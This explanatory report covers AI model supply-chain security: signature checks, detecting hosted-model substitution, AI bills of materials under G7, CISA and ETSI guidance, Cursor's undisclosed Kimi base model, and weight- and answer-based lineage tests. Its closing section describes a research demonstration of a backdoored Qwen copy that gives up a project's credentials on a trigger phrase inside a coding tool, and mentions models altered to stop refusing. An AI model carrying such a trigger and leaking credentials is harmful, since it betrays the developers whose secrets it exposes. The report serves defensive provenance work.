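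It is harder to establish how often users verify signatures. The closest figure comes from Docker Hub's older signing system, which could check an image's signature during download. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of downloads used it ten years after its launch. The software behind it was no longer maintained and many users had moved to other tools, so the figure understates total signature checking on Docker images. Docker has since moved to shut the system down. If model users behave at all similarly, signatures will protect few of them unless download tools check signatures automatically.

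Automatic checks also have problems. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has offered a setting that refuses a release with weaker signing evidence than an earlier release of the same package. The idea is that a thief with a maintainer's password will upload by hand, so the release will lack the project's usual signed record. Santos-Grueiro tested the setting on 1,000 popular packages and reconstructed 12 real attacks that used stolen credentials.

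The setting blocked 16 of the popular packages, 14 of them because of the same legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all in packages that had published signed evidence before the attack. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past it by adding evidence, because the rule checks only that evidence exists, not whose it is. Checking the full signing identity is stricter but raises many needless alerts, because the identity often includes a version label that changes with each release. This check raised an alert on 75.8% of packages with two or more signed releases, compared with 13.9% when the label was left out.

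Waiting before installing a release worked better against these attacks. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41. Model users could adopt the same rule at no cost, though nobody has measured how quickly hubs catch malicious models in general.

### Whether a hosted service runs the model it names

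None of this helps a customer who never receives the model files. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so the customer sends a question and gets only text back. If the water firm rented its model this way, the provider could save money by running a smaller or more heavily compressed model under the same name, and the firm would have no file to hash.

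Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect this from the outside. Asking the model what it is works poorly, since a hidden instruction can make it claim another name, and models can rarely identify their own size or compression. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 answers from each version of a model to tell compressed models from the originals. Accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same approach had distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time. Standard benchmarks were little better at detecting compression. On one general-knowledge test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%.

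A statistical test compares many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy. It measures how similar answers are within each set and across the two sets:

*difference = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity across the sets)*

For a question with two possible answers, a matching pair of answers counts as 1 and any other pair as 0. Suppose the genuine model returns "yes" 90% of the time and the substitute 50%. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.82, two from the substitute with 0.50, and one from each with 0.50. The difference is 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. If the provider uses the substitute for only a fifth of requests, the service returns "yes" 82% of the time and the difference falls to about 0.013, a twenty-fifth as large. The difference is proportional to the square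 of the share of requests substituted, so a provider that substitutes only occasionally is much harder to catch.

Cai and colleagues saw this in practice. They set the test to wrongly flag an honest provider 5% of the time. When a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model, the test flagged the provider about equally often, so it was not detecting the substitution. For smaller models, it usually failed even when every answer came from the compressed version.

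The probabilities that a model assigns to each word give a stronger signal, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 did not reveal them. These probabilities also vary slightly between machines and software versions. Even when Cai and colleagues set services to always pick the most likely word, the answers never exactly matched those of their own copy of the model across 100 questions.

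Honest variation of this kind causes false accusations. *CertClaim* (2026) observes that several later tests compare a service with the claimed model in a single configuration, so an honest provider that changes its settings appears to be cheating. Methods based on a model's "fingerprint" can also make the opposite error and accept an altered copy of the claimed model, because the copy may still resemble that model more than any other.

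*API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes a change of settings from a change of model by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. Changing the settings tends to make a whole batch of answers more or less surprising, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain surprising under any settings. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute model, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions.

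These results are much better, but an alarm would still be weak grounds for an accusation. If five out of 100 services cheated in this way, one round of testing with a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false-alarm rate would flag about three cheats and seven honest providers. The auditor also needs a copy of the claimed model to score the answers, so this method can't be used on closed models.

Secure hardware allows a more direct check. Some recent processors, including NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, can run a program in a protected area and issue a signed statement of what is running there. A customer compares the hash of the weights in that statement with the one the developer published. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%, and increased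 the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds, or 16%. They did not test larger models spread over many chips.

The customer then has to trust the chip maker, and the provider has to offer the service. The developer must also have published a hash to compare with, which an OMS manifest could supply. But if the provider compresses the weights before serving them, it will report a hash that the developer never signed. The customer would need a signed record of the compression. The water firm also lacks such a record for its downloaded copy.

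## What the G7 and ETSI ask developers to record

A signed statement can link a compressed model to its original only if someone recorded how the original was compressed. Two recent documents set out what to record. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of entries for an AI bill of materials. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), European standard EN 304 223, covers AI security more broadly and includes rules on documenting models, publishing hashes and testing third-party weights.

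### The G7's fifty entries

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. It is most useful after someone finds a flaw in a component, because an organisation can search its SBOMs for that component instead of inspecting every system it runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was already saying in 2023 that SBOMs should cover AI models and their data.

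The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group consists of agencies from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, working with the European Commission. Its *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* (2026) lists fifty entries in seven "clusters". These entries add to those that the bill of materials for any software should have.

| Cluster | Entries | What they describe |
|---|---|---|
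| Metadata | 10 | The bill itself, including its author, signature, date and format |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its producer, its components and how data moves between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, training and limits |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's source, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
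| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures such as uptime |

The model entries suit third-party weights fairly well. The producer entry can hold several names, so a bill can list both the company that trained a model and whoever fine-tuned it. The identifier should be one that a program can look up, such as a standard package address or a Git version identifier. The hash entry can cover the weights, and a second entry names the hash function so that a recipient can recompute the hash. Training properties describe the methods, such as fine-tuning, and may link to the model card. The licence entry can also state whether the weights, architecture, data and training are open.

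A model's lineage belongs in the model description, with its capabilities and known limitations, and has no separate entry. Because the description is free text, a program looking for every descendant of a faulty model would have to interpret it. The metadata cluster has an entry for relationships between components, where an author can record that one is "largely derived" from another. An author could use this entry to make a model's lineage searchable, although the agencies mention only uses for ordinary software.

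The agencies allow "unknown" for a model's version if the producer gave none, and for its hash if the author of the bill of materials has no access to the file. Because of the hash exception, a customer's bill for a hosted model may contain nothing that ties it to a particular file. The agencies also considered an entry for how much a system can decide by itself, but left it out, partly because countries may handle this differently.

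None of the fifty entries is mandatory, and the agencies say that a bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" to improve security. Organisations also need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The list may still influence what customers ask for. According to a law firm's briefing, Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the list could help companies meet some of their obligations under the EU AI Act. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026) publicised the list to US water utilities within a day or so of its publication, so the water firm's customers could well ask for a bill of materials.

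### What the water firm could enter

The uploader's page might name the base model and a licence but give no information about the fine-tuning data. The firm writes the bill of materials because nobody else in the supply chain has.

| Model entry | What the firm enters | How far it can vouch for the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name on the uploader's page | Verifies it on the page |
| Identifier | The repository's address and Git version | Verifies it by downloading that version again |
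| Version | "Unknown" | Cannot fill it, because the uploader gave none |
| Timestamp | The date of the last change on the hub | Verifies the upload date, but not when training ended |
| Producer | The original developer and the account's name | Copies both on trust, without knowing who owns the account |
| Description | Abilities and limitations; the base model's name | Tests some abilities, but copies the lineage on trust |
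| Hash value | The hash of the downloaded file | Verifies it by computing it |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Verifies it, having chosen the function |
| Properties | The number of parameters and the shape of the layers | Verifies them from the file |
| Input-output properties | Text in and text out, with a maximum length | Verifies them by running the model |
| Training properties | A link to the base developer's account of its training | Copies this on trust and cannot describe the fine-tuning |
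| Licence | The licence on the uploader's page | Copies it on trust, but can compare it with the base model's licence |
| External references | Links to the base model's card and paper | Verifies that they exist, but not that they describe this copy |

The firm can identify its file precisely, but it must rely on the uploader's claim about where the file came from, and it has no information about the most recent training. It could test the claimed lineage against the base model, but it would still not learn what data the uploader used, so all ten dataset entries for the fine-tuning would be empty.

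Each utility could still use the bill to check that its installed file is the one the firm examined. If a researcher later reported that exact file as malicious, a search for the hash would find it.

### CISA's general list and the two file formats

On 29 July 2026 CISA and 17 partner agencies published *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), a list of 17 data fields for all software that replaces a US list from 2021. The additions include hashes, licences and the author's signature. The list applies to AI systems too, but it has no AI-specific fields and refers readers to the G7 document for those.

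The two lists differ in ways that affect modified models. CISA asks for exactly one producer for each component, while the G7 allows several. If no producer is clear, CISA tells the author to record the component's provenance as unknown, which is probably the accurate entry when the producer is an anonymous account. CISA also defines a dependency as something a component needs to operate. A compressed model runs without its parent, so a bill of materials that followed this definition strictly could leave the parent out.

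CISA's rule on missing information is stricter than the G7's. The author has to say whether a fact is unknown or deliberately withheld, so a developer that knows what data it used but prefers not to say could not list that data as unknown. The recipient may treat a bill of materials as incomplete if essential facts are withheld.

Under the general list, authors should also include every component, so that a recipient can conclude that the software does not contain a vulnerable component if the bill does not list it. That conclusion is safe for a program whose parts are all known, but it would be unsafe for the water firm's model, which might have an ancestor that the uploader never mentioned.

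Two file formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, are widely used for these lists, and CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used machine-readable format. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes how CycloneDX represents a model. The file begins with the format's name and version and a serial number for the bill of materials. It then lists the model as a component, with its name, version, package address, licence and links. Another section holds information from the model card, such as datasets and limitations. SPDX holds similar information and can describe models and datasets as separate items and state how they are related.

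*TAIBOM* (2025) calls the trust guarantees in the AI adaptations of both formats "limited and often unverifiable", and proposes adding signed claims about data, code and the links between them.

### The British code that became a European standard

The UK government published its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025, and planned from the start to use it as the basis for an international standard at ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI issued a technical specification that April and adopted the European standard on 8 December. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard also builds on earlier guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. The standard has the same thirteen principles as the UK code, and its provisions on third-party models are almost word for word the same.

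Both documents assign duties by role. A developer is anyone who creates or adapts a model or system, including an individual, so the anonymous uploader counts as one. A system operator is an organisation that embeds or deploys a system, or does so for others under contract. The utilities are operators, and the water firm is probably both an operator and a developer. Under the UK code's guidance, organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope. This seems to exclude a hub such as Hugging Face when it only hosts other people's files.

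"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The published ETSI text uses them as follows.

| Provision | Whose task | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Release hashes for model components that others receive | Developers | Shall |
| Record how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it | Developers | Shall |
| List training-data sources, limitations and possible failures in the system's documentation | Developers | Should |
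| Make the documentation available to operators | Developers | Should |
| Be able to justify, in documents, using a model that is not well documented or secured | Operators | Shall |
| Assess the risks of such a model and have measures to reduce them | Developers and operators | Shall |
| Share those documents with end-users | Operators | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use | Developers and operators | Shall |
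| Use independent security testers | Developers and operators | Should |

The requirement to publish hashes is clear and easy to meet. ETSI says the hashes let others "verify the authenticity" of a component, but this overstates what hashes can do without a signature, which the standard does not require.

The gap is larger for training data. A developer has to record where its public data came from, but the standard only recommends giving that documentation to operators. The original developer in the water example could therefore meet every documentation requirement and give the firm only a hash. The requirements themselves may not apply to every publisher of open weights. ETSI says some developer provisions are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models and refers readers to a separate guide.

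An operator may use a poorly documented model if it gives a written reason. ETSI's example is that no other supplier was available. The water firm would struggle to give that reason, since it could have downloaded the original model from its developer and done the fine-tuning and compression itself. Writing the justification might at least make the firm consider this option.

Re-running evaluations is more demanding, and it addresses the risk that an altered model has lost some of the original's protections. The firm could repeat the original developer's published tests on its own copy and compare the scores. But the standard does not specify which evaluations to run, how many are enough or what result should rule a model out. Replaying old alarms would arguably meet the standard, despite the gaps in that test.

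The standard requires developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and of how those assets depend on each other. It does not require a bill of materials by name, but a bill in the G7's form would be one way to keep that inventory.

### What legal force the standard has

EN 304 223 is a European standard, so national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The deadline created no duty for companies. A "shall" in the text binds a company only if the company claims to follow the standard, or if a contract or law requires it to.

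EU law presumes that a product following some European standards meets certain legal requirements. There is no sign that this presumption applies to EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*. In its 2025 catalogue entry for the standard, EVS, Estonia's standards body, lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The documentation duties in the AI Act have their own legal basis, and a company can't assume that following the standard will satisfy them.

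The utilities could require the firm to meet the standard by writing it into their contracts. The firm could not pass the requirement on to the uploader or the original developer in the same way.

### How complete the records are

Erfan and colleagues made the largest measurement so far of what an AI bill of materials would contain in practice. They produced a CycloneDX bill for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads, using a generator from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The generator also scores each bill out of 100, and the average score was 54.3.

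This score makes the records look better than they are. It adds up five categories, each worth a fixed number of points, according to the share of fields that have an entry:

*score = (20 × required fields + 20 × metadata + 20 × basic model details + 30 × model card + 10 × links) × penalty*

On average, the models had 100% of the required fields, 40% of the metadata, 82% of the basic details, 20% of the model-card fields and 68% of the links. These earned 20, 8, 16.4, 5.9 and 6.8 points respectively, or about 57 in total, and the penalty for missing important fields accounts for the rest of the difference. But the 20 points for required fields are for items such as the format's name and the bill's serial number, which the generator supplies. No model scored below 46.6, so even a model with a nearly empty page gets almost half the points.

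The individual fields are more informative:

| Field | Share of bills with an entry |
|---|---|
| Description of any kind | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Description with more than placeholder text | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The zeros probably mean that the generator failed to find the information or to put it in the right field, because it is hard to believe that not one of almost 98,000 fairly popular models has a page that states its intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect their results. *ES-Trace* (2026) points out that generators commonly take their entries from the model card's metadata, and that studies that rely on their scores do not check whether a missing fact appears in a document that the card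 links to.

The low figures therefore reflect both what publishers left out and what the tool missed. Either way, someone who receives only the finished bill lacks the information. Publishers' habits do seem to affect the figures, though. Among models whose bills cited a research paper, 65% also named a dataset, compared with 35% of the rest.

High scores are also weak evidence that a model's history is clear. The top score was 68.7, shared by 269 models, many of them repackaged or compressed copies in GGUF. The score does not cover the build records that Liu and Tsai found missing from such files, so a copy can score among the highest on the hub even if no one can trace how its publisher made it.

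Records made during training should be more dependable than ones pieced together from a web page afterwards. *AIGen* (2026) presents a tool that takes facts directly from the software that manages a model's training, then uses a language model to write the descriptive parts of an SPDX bill. In a preliminary test on eight projects, the tool was highly accurate on structured fields but had more trouble with the prose. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which creates and signs a bill during training and includes hashes and details of the datasets. Such tools could help the original developer or the uploader, but the water firm can't use them on training that has already taken place.

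Completeness is also much easier to measure than accuracy. If an uploader names the wrong parent model, the bill of materials gets the same completeness score as if they had named the right one.

Even ordinary software has incomplete bills of materials. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a test of seven tools on 50 popular Rust projects, in which the tools consistently found fewer components than the reference data listed. In other work the survey covers, no tool could supply identifiers and licences for every component in a project. CISA says data quality has improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate bills, but it cites no test. The tools may well have improved since these studies. Models are harder to document because a weights file contains no list of its ancestors or training data, whereas software projects often keep a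 list of the packages they use.

### Whether bills of materials reduce harm

CISA says that organisations with SBOMs respond significantly faster to newly discovered vulnerabilities than those without. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, makes a similar claim for AI systems. Neither gives figures. The claim is plausible, since searching a list is quicker than inspecting every machine, but nobody seems to have properly measured how much time SBOMs have saved or how much damage they have prevented, even for ordinary software.

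A bill of materials would have done little to prevent the attacks through Hugging Face. For the fake Privacy Filter, it would at most have recorded which model the victim had downloaded. That record could have helped a large company find which of its machines held the files after HiddenLayer published its warning. For the names that Unit 42 took over, if the bill included the old model's hash, comparing it with the new download's hash would have exposed the swap.

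Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to trace, because fine-tuned and compressed copies can keep them under different names and hashes. A scanner that looks for the faulty model's hash will not find those copies. A warning about the base model would reach the water utilities only if the uploader had named that model truthfully, the firm had copied the name into its bill of materials, and somebody searched the description for it.

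## Cursor's Composer 2 and tests of model ancestry

Well-known companies also leave out the names of parent models. In March 2026 Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

### How the base model came to light

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* attributed the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model on a large body of data. The post did not name the existing model.

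A developer who posts as Fynn found the name within hours. According to VentureBeat, Fynn routed Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request, and saw a model identifier containing `kimi-k2p5-rl`. The letters "rl" usually stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and soon blocked it again. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's own employees with the discovery.

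Cursor's staff quickly confirmed the connection, which the identifier alone could not prove because a company could leave an old name on a new model. Lee Robinson, a vice-president, said about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to do better with the next model.

Cursor's researchers then published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. They chose it partly for its coding knowledge and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. They trained it further on data that was mostly code, extended the length of text it could handle, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions, updating all of its parameters. They also added new layers, trained from scratch, to make it answer faster. Rush thanked Kimi's team in a post on Cursor's blog,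 *A technical report on Composer 2*. In April the launch post mentioned the technical report but still did not name Kimi.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May, built from the same saved copy of Kimi, and this time the base was publicly known from the start. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that, according to Cursor, further training took 85% of the compute. Composer 2 also drew political attention, and The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* mentions a congressional letter to Anysphere.

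### What Kimi's licence required

Kimi K2.5 uses the permissive MIT licence with one added condition, which a commenter quotes in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative of it must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5" if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the same condition from the licence of the earlier Kimi K2.

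The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) put Cursor's reported annualised revenue at over $2 billion, or about $167 million a month, which is eight times the threshold. If Cursor had no permission beyond the public licence, it probably should have displayed Kimi's name.

Cursor may have had separate permission. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". The partnership's terms are not public, so it is unclear whether they waived the attribution duty. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have met the duty at first, but Moonshot, the licensor, did not complain. The episode ended with an admission and a promise, but no finding of a breach.

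Licence terms also get lost on Hugging Face. Many models list no licence, and others list terms that conflict with the licence of the model they were built from. Laufer and colleagues, who traced how models on the hub descend from one another, found that licences tend to change from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones, often in violation of the parent's licence. (Copyleft licences require derivatives to stay open.) Someone who modifies a model cannot grant rights that the original developer kept, so a user who relies on the newer licence could still be in breach of the original.

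Those trees rely on what uploaders declared, so they cannot show how common undeclared parents are. Finding undeclared parents requires testing the models themselves.

### Comparing the weights

A new model's weights start as random numbers. Two models trained from separate random starts end up with different weights, even if they have the same design and training data. A fine-tuned copy starts from its parent's weights and usually stays close to them.

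Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit checks whether models are related in two stages, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. The kit first compares configuration files, which list details such as the number and width of a model's layers, and classes models with identical specifications as related. If the result is unclear, it loads the weights and makes five comparisons.

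| Part of the model | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embeddings (the list of numbers that represents each token) | How the tokens lie in relation to one another |
| Embeddings | The sizes of these lists, which reflect how common words were in training |
| Normalisation layers (small layers that keep values in a workable range) | Their weights, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| The whole stack of layers | How the overall strength of the weights varies with depth |
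| A sample of matching layers | The individual weights |

The kit compares individual weights using cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If three of the parent's weights are 3, −1 and 2, and the same weights in the fine-tuned copy are 3.1, −0.9 and 1.8, the products add up to 13.8, the lengths multiply to about 13.83, and the similarity is 0.998. For an unrelated model with weights of 1, 3 and 0.2, the similarity to the parent is 0.03. Three weights can easily be similar by chance, but large samples of weights are not.

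The kit combines the five comparisons into a score between 0 and 1, and Cisco treats 0.70 or more as a match. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves them out of the score, because developers often reuse each other's tokenizers. For example, StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer although their weights are unrelated.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs and 56 unrelated ones. It got four wrong, which the published percentages imply were three misses and one false match. It recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy. The errors involved drastic changes, such as rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field, or distilling a 12-layer model into one with four layers of half the width by training the smaller model to imitate the larger one's output. Cisco chose the pairs and the threshold, so an independent test would be more convincing.

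The kit could help the water firm, which has its own copy and can download the original model. A match would support the uploader's claim about the base model.

### A test with a known rate of false alarms

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that, unlike Cisco's score, gives the probability that unrelated models would match by chance. The test's null hypothesis (the assumption it tries to reject) is that the two models started from separate sets of random numbers.

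The test works because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers, so there is no reason to expect unit 5 in one model to resemble unit 5 in a separately trained model. Fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy should still resemble unit 5 in its parent.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then measures how well the pairs follow the original order:

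*r = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in position) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of units. Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 in the first model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in the second. Two units are each one place out, so the squared differences add up to 2 and *r* = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If they pair with units 4, 1, 5, 3 and 2, the squared differences add up to 24 and *r* = −0.2.

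Of the 120 possible orders for five units, five give an *r* of 0.9 or more. Unrelated models would therefore score that high about 4% of the time, which is the p-value. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to store. One of the related models was Llemma, a fine-tuned version of CodeLlama, which is itself a fine-tuned version of Llama 2. Zhu and colleagues put the training added since Llama 2 at 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount Llama 2 was trained on. The test also confirmed that the larger Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

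Six of the 21 models were trained from scratch yet share an architecture. If the first stage of Cisco's kit classed every pair with a shared architecture as related, it would make many false matches. Cisco reports that the kit correctly separated Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction, so its rule may be narrower than Help Net Security's description suggests.

Someone hiding a copied model could defeat this version of Zhu and colleagues' test by shuffling the model's units. The researchers therefore designed another version that pairs one model's units with the other's twice, each time using a different set of weights. The two sets have to be shuffled together for a model to keep working, so if the models are related, the two pairings agree whatever order the units are in. This version gives no exact guarantee about false alarms, but its results on 141 pairs of unrelated models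 were close to what chance would predict.

The shuffle-resistant test also works on models with different designs. Meta made a smaller model by pruning Llama 3.1, or cutting parts out, and Zhu and colleagues identified which Llama 3.1 layers the smaller model's layers came from. They also found that StripedHyena, a hybrid model, shared some parts with a Mistral model. The test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

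### Comparing the answers

Outsiders could not use these methods on Composer 2 because Cursor offers the model only as a service. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only a model's answers. The test sends the same short, random prompts to the suspected copy, the possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models. It avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which most models would complete in the same way.

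The test statistic is the share of prompts on which two models produce the same next token. For each control model, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The test identifies the possible parent as a parent only if it rejects this hypothesis for every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 350. The usual formula for comparing two shares is:

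*z = (difference between the shares) ÷ √(2 × p × (1 − p) ÷ number of prompts)*

Here *p* is the average of the two shares, 0.385. Dividing the difference of 0.07 by about 0.0218 gives *z* = 3.2. If the true rates of agreement were equal, a gap this large in the parent's favour would occur about 6 times in 10,000. With ten controls, the strictest threshold after correcting for repeated testing is 50 in 10,000, so the result passes. With only 100 prompts and the same shares, the p-value would be about 0.15, too high to identify a parent.

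Nikolić and colleagues tested over 600 models from Hugging Face in two groups, those with 1 to 4 billion parameters and those with fewer than 1 billion. With 3,000 prompts, the test found 80–90% of the true parents, and 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct. With more prompts, it found more true parents but also more false ones, because it began to pick up weaker similarities that had other causes.

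The choice of controls matters even more. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of declared parents were correct among the larger models and fewer than 10% among the smaller ones. The smaller group included specialised models. A medical model can resemble another medical model without descending from it, and if all the controls are general-purpose models, that resemblance looks like ancestry.

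The table compares the three methods. All the figures come from the people who developed them.

| Method | Access | Tested on | Matches that were false | Related models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's kit | Weights | 111 pairs | 1 of 53 | 3 of 55 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 210 pairs | None reported | 0 of 69 |
| Nikolić and colleagues, larger models, 1,000 prompts | Answers | 100 derived models | 1% | 14% |
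| Nikolić and colleagues, smaller models, 1,000 prompts | Answers | 383 derived models | 6% | 32% |

Even a low false-match rate may produce several false matches in a broad search. Cisco's kit can compare a model with a database of about 150 base models. In Cisco's test, it wrongly matched one of 56 unrelated pairs. At that rate, each search would return two or three false matches on average. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single error, and the real number could be much lower because Cisco deliberately included difficult unrelated pairs.

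### Heavy retraining and distillation

Composer 2's ancestry would have been hard to detect with a test that compares models' answers. By Robinson's figure, Cursor used three times as much compute for further training as Moonshot had used to train the base model. Llemma's further training from Llama 2 was only about three-eighths of the original training. Even moderate retraining can obscure a relationship in a model's answers. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's output was less similar to that of its descendant CodeLlama than to that of two independently trained models.

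Cursor's product also adds its own instructions, tool descriptions and details of recent files to each prompt. This text would affect the next token, and an outsider could not easily give the control models the same text. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, while the models that Nikolić and colleagues tested had at most 4 billion. The researchers also did not test models whose developers had deliberately altered their answers to hide their origin.

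The relationship would probably be much easier to detect with access to the weights, though Zhu and colleagues did not test retraining on this scale.

Distillation is harder to classify. Zhu and colleagues count a distilled model as independent if its training started from its own random weights, even if it learned everything from another model's answers. Distillation might still matter to a buyer worried about inherited faults or to a developer whose terms forbid it, and testing the weights for a shared origin would not address either concern. Comparing the models' answers might reveal some resemblance, but it could not show whether one model had learned from the other or both had learned from similar data.

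### What a test could prove in a dispute

Ancestry is only one part of a licence claim. To show that Cursor had broken Kimi's licence, Moonshot would have needed to prove that Composer 2 came from Kimi, that the public licence applied, that Cursor's revenue exceeded the threshold and that its interface did not display Kimi's name. Cursor admitted the ancestry, but the question of what its arrangement through Fireworks allowed remained open, and no lineage test could have answered it.

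A very small p-value in Zhu and colleagues' test shows that two models share an origin, but either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third model. A developer accusing a rival of copying its model would have to use release dates, training records or comparisons with other models to rule out a common ancestor.

A court could also misread the p-value as the chance that the supplier is innocent. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the p-value of 6 in 10,000 is the chance of seeing such a large gap if the true rates of agreement were equal. It does not account for badly chosen controls, so a supplier accused on this evidence could reasonably ask for a new test with models from its own field.

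Evidence from the weights is much stronger. The false-alarm guarantee of Zhu and colleagues' exact test depends on assumptions about how only one of the two models was trained. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore rely on the test without trusting the other company's account. An independent expert who tested authenticated weights from both sides could probably support a finding of shared origin. A judge would still have to decide what that finding meant under the licence or copyright law.

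An answer-based test seems better suited to use early on, when a customer or developer is deciding whether to ask for records or access to the weights. Ending a contract on its result alone would be risky. A contract could reduce the uncertainty by requiring the supplier to name the base model, letting an independent examiner compare the weights, and setting the method and threshold in advance.

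## Backdoored weights that pass file checks

A bill of materials can help people find a faulty model only after someone has noticed the fault, and a well-made backdoor is hard to notice. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, describes a backdoor that the security company's researchers hid in a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. When they ran the copy in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool, a trigger phrase caused the model to hand over the project's credentials.

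According to Help Net Security, the company used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. The demonstration covers one model in one tool, and the theft depended on the access Codex gave the model. A model that only shows text to a person could not have sent the credentials by itself.

"Abliterated" models have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery calls them the most popular reason for downloading modified weights without checking them, but its warning covers any edited model, including fine-tuned copies like the water firm's.

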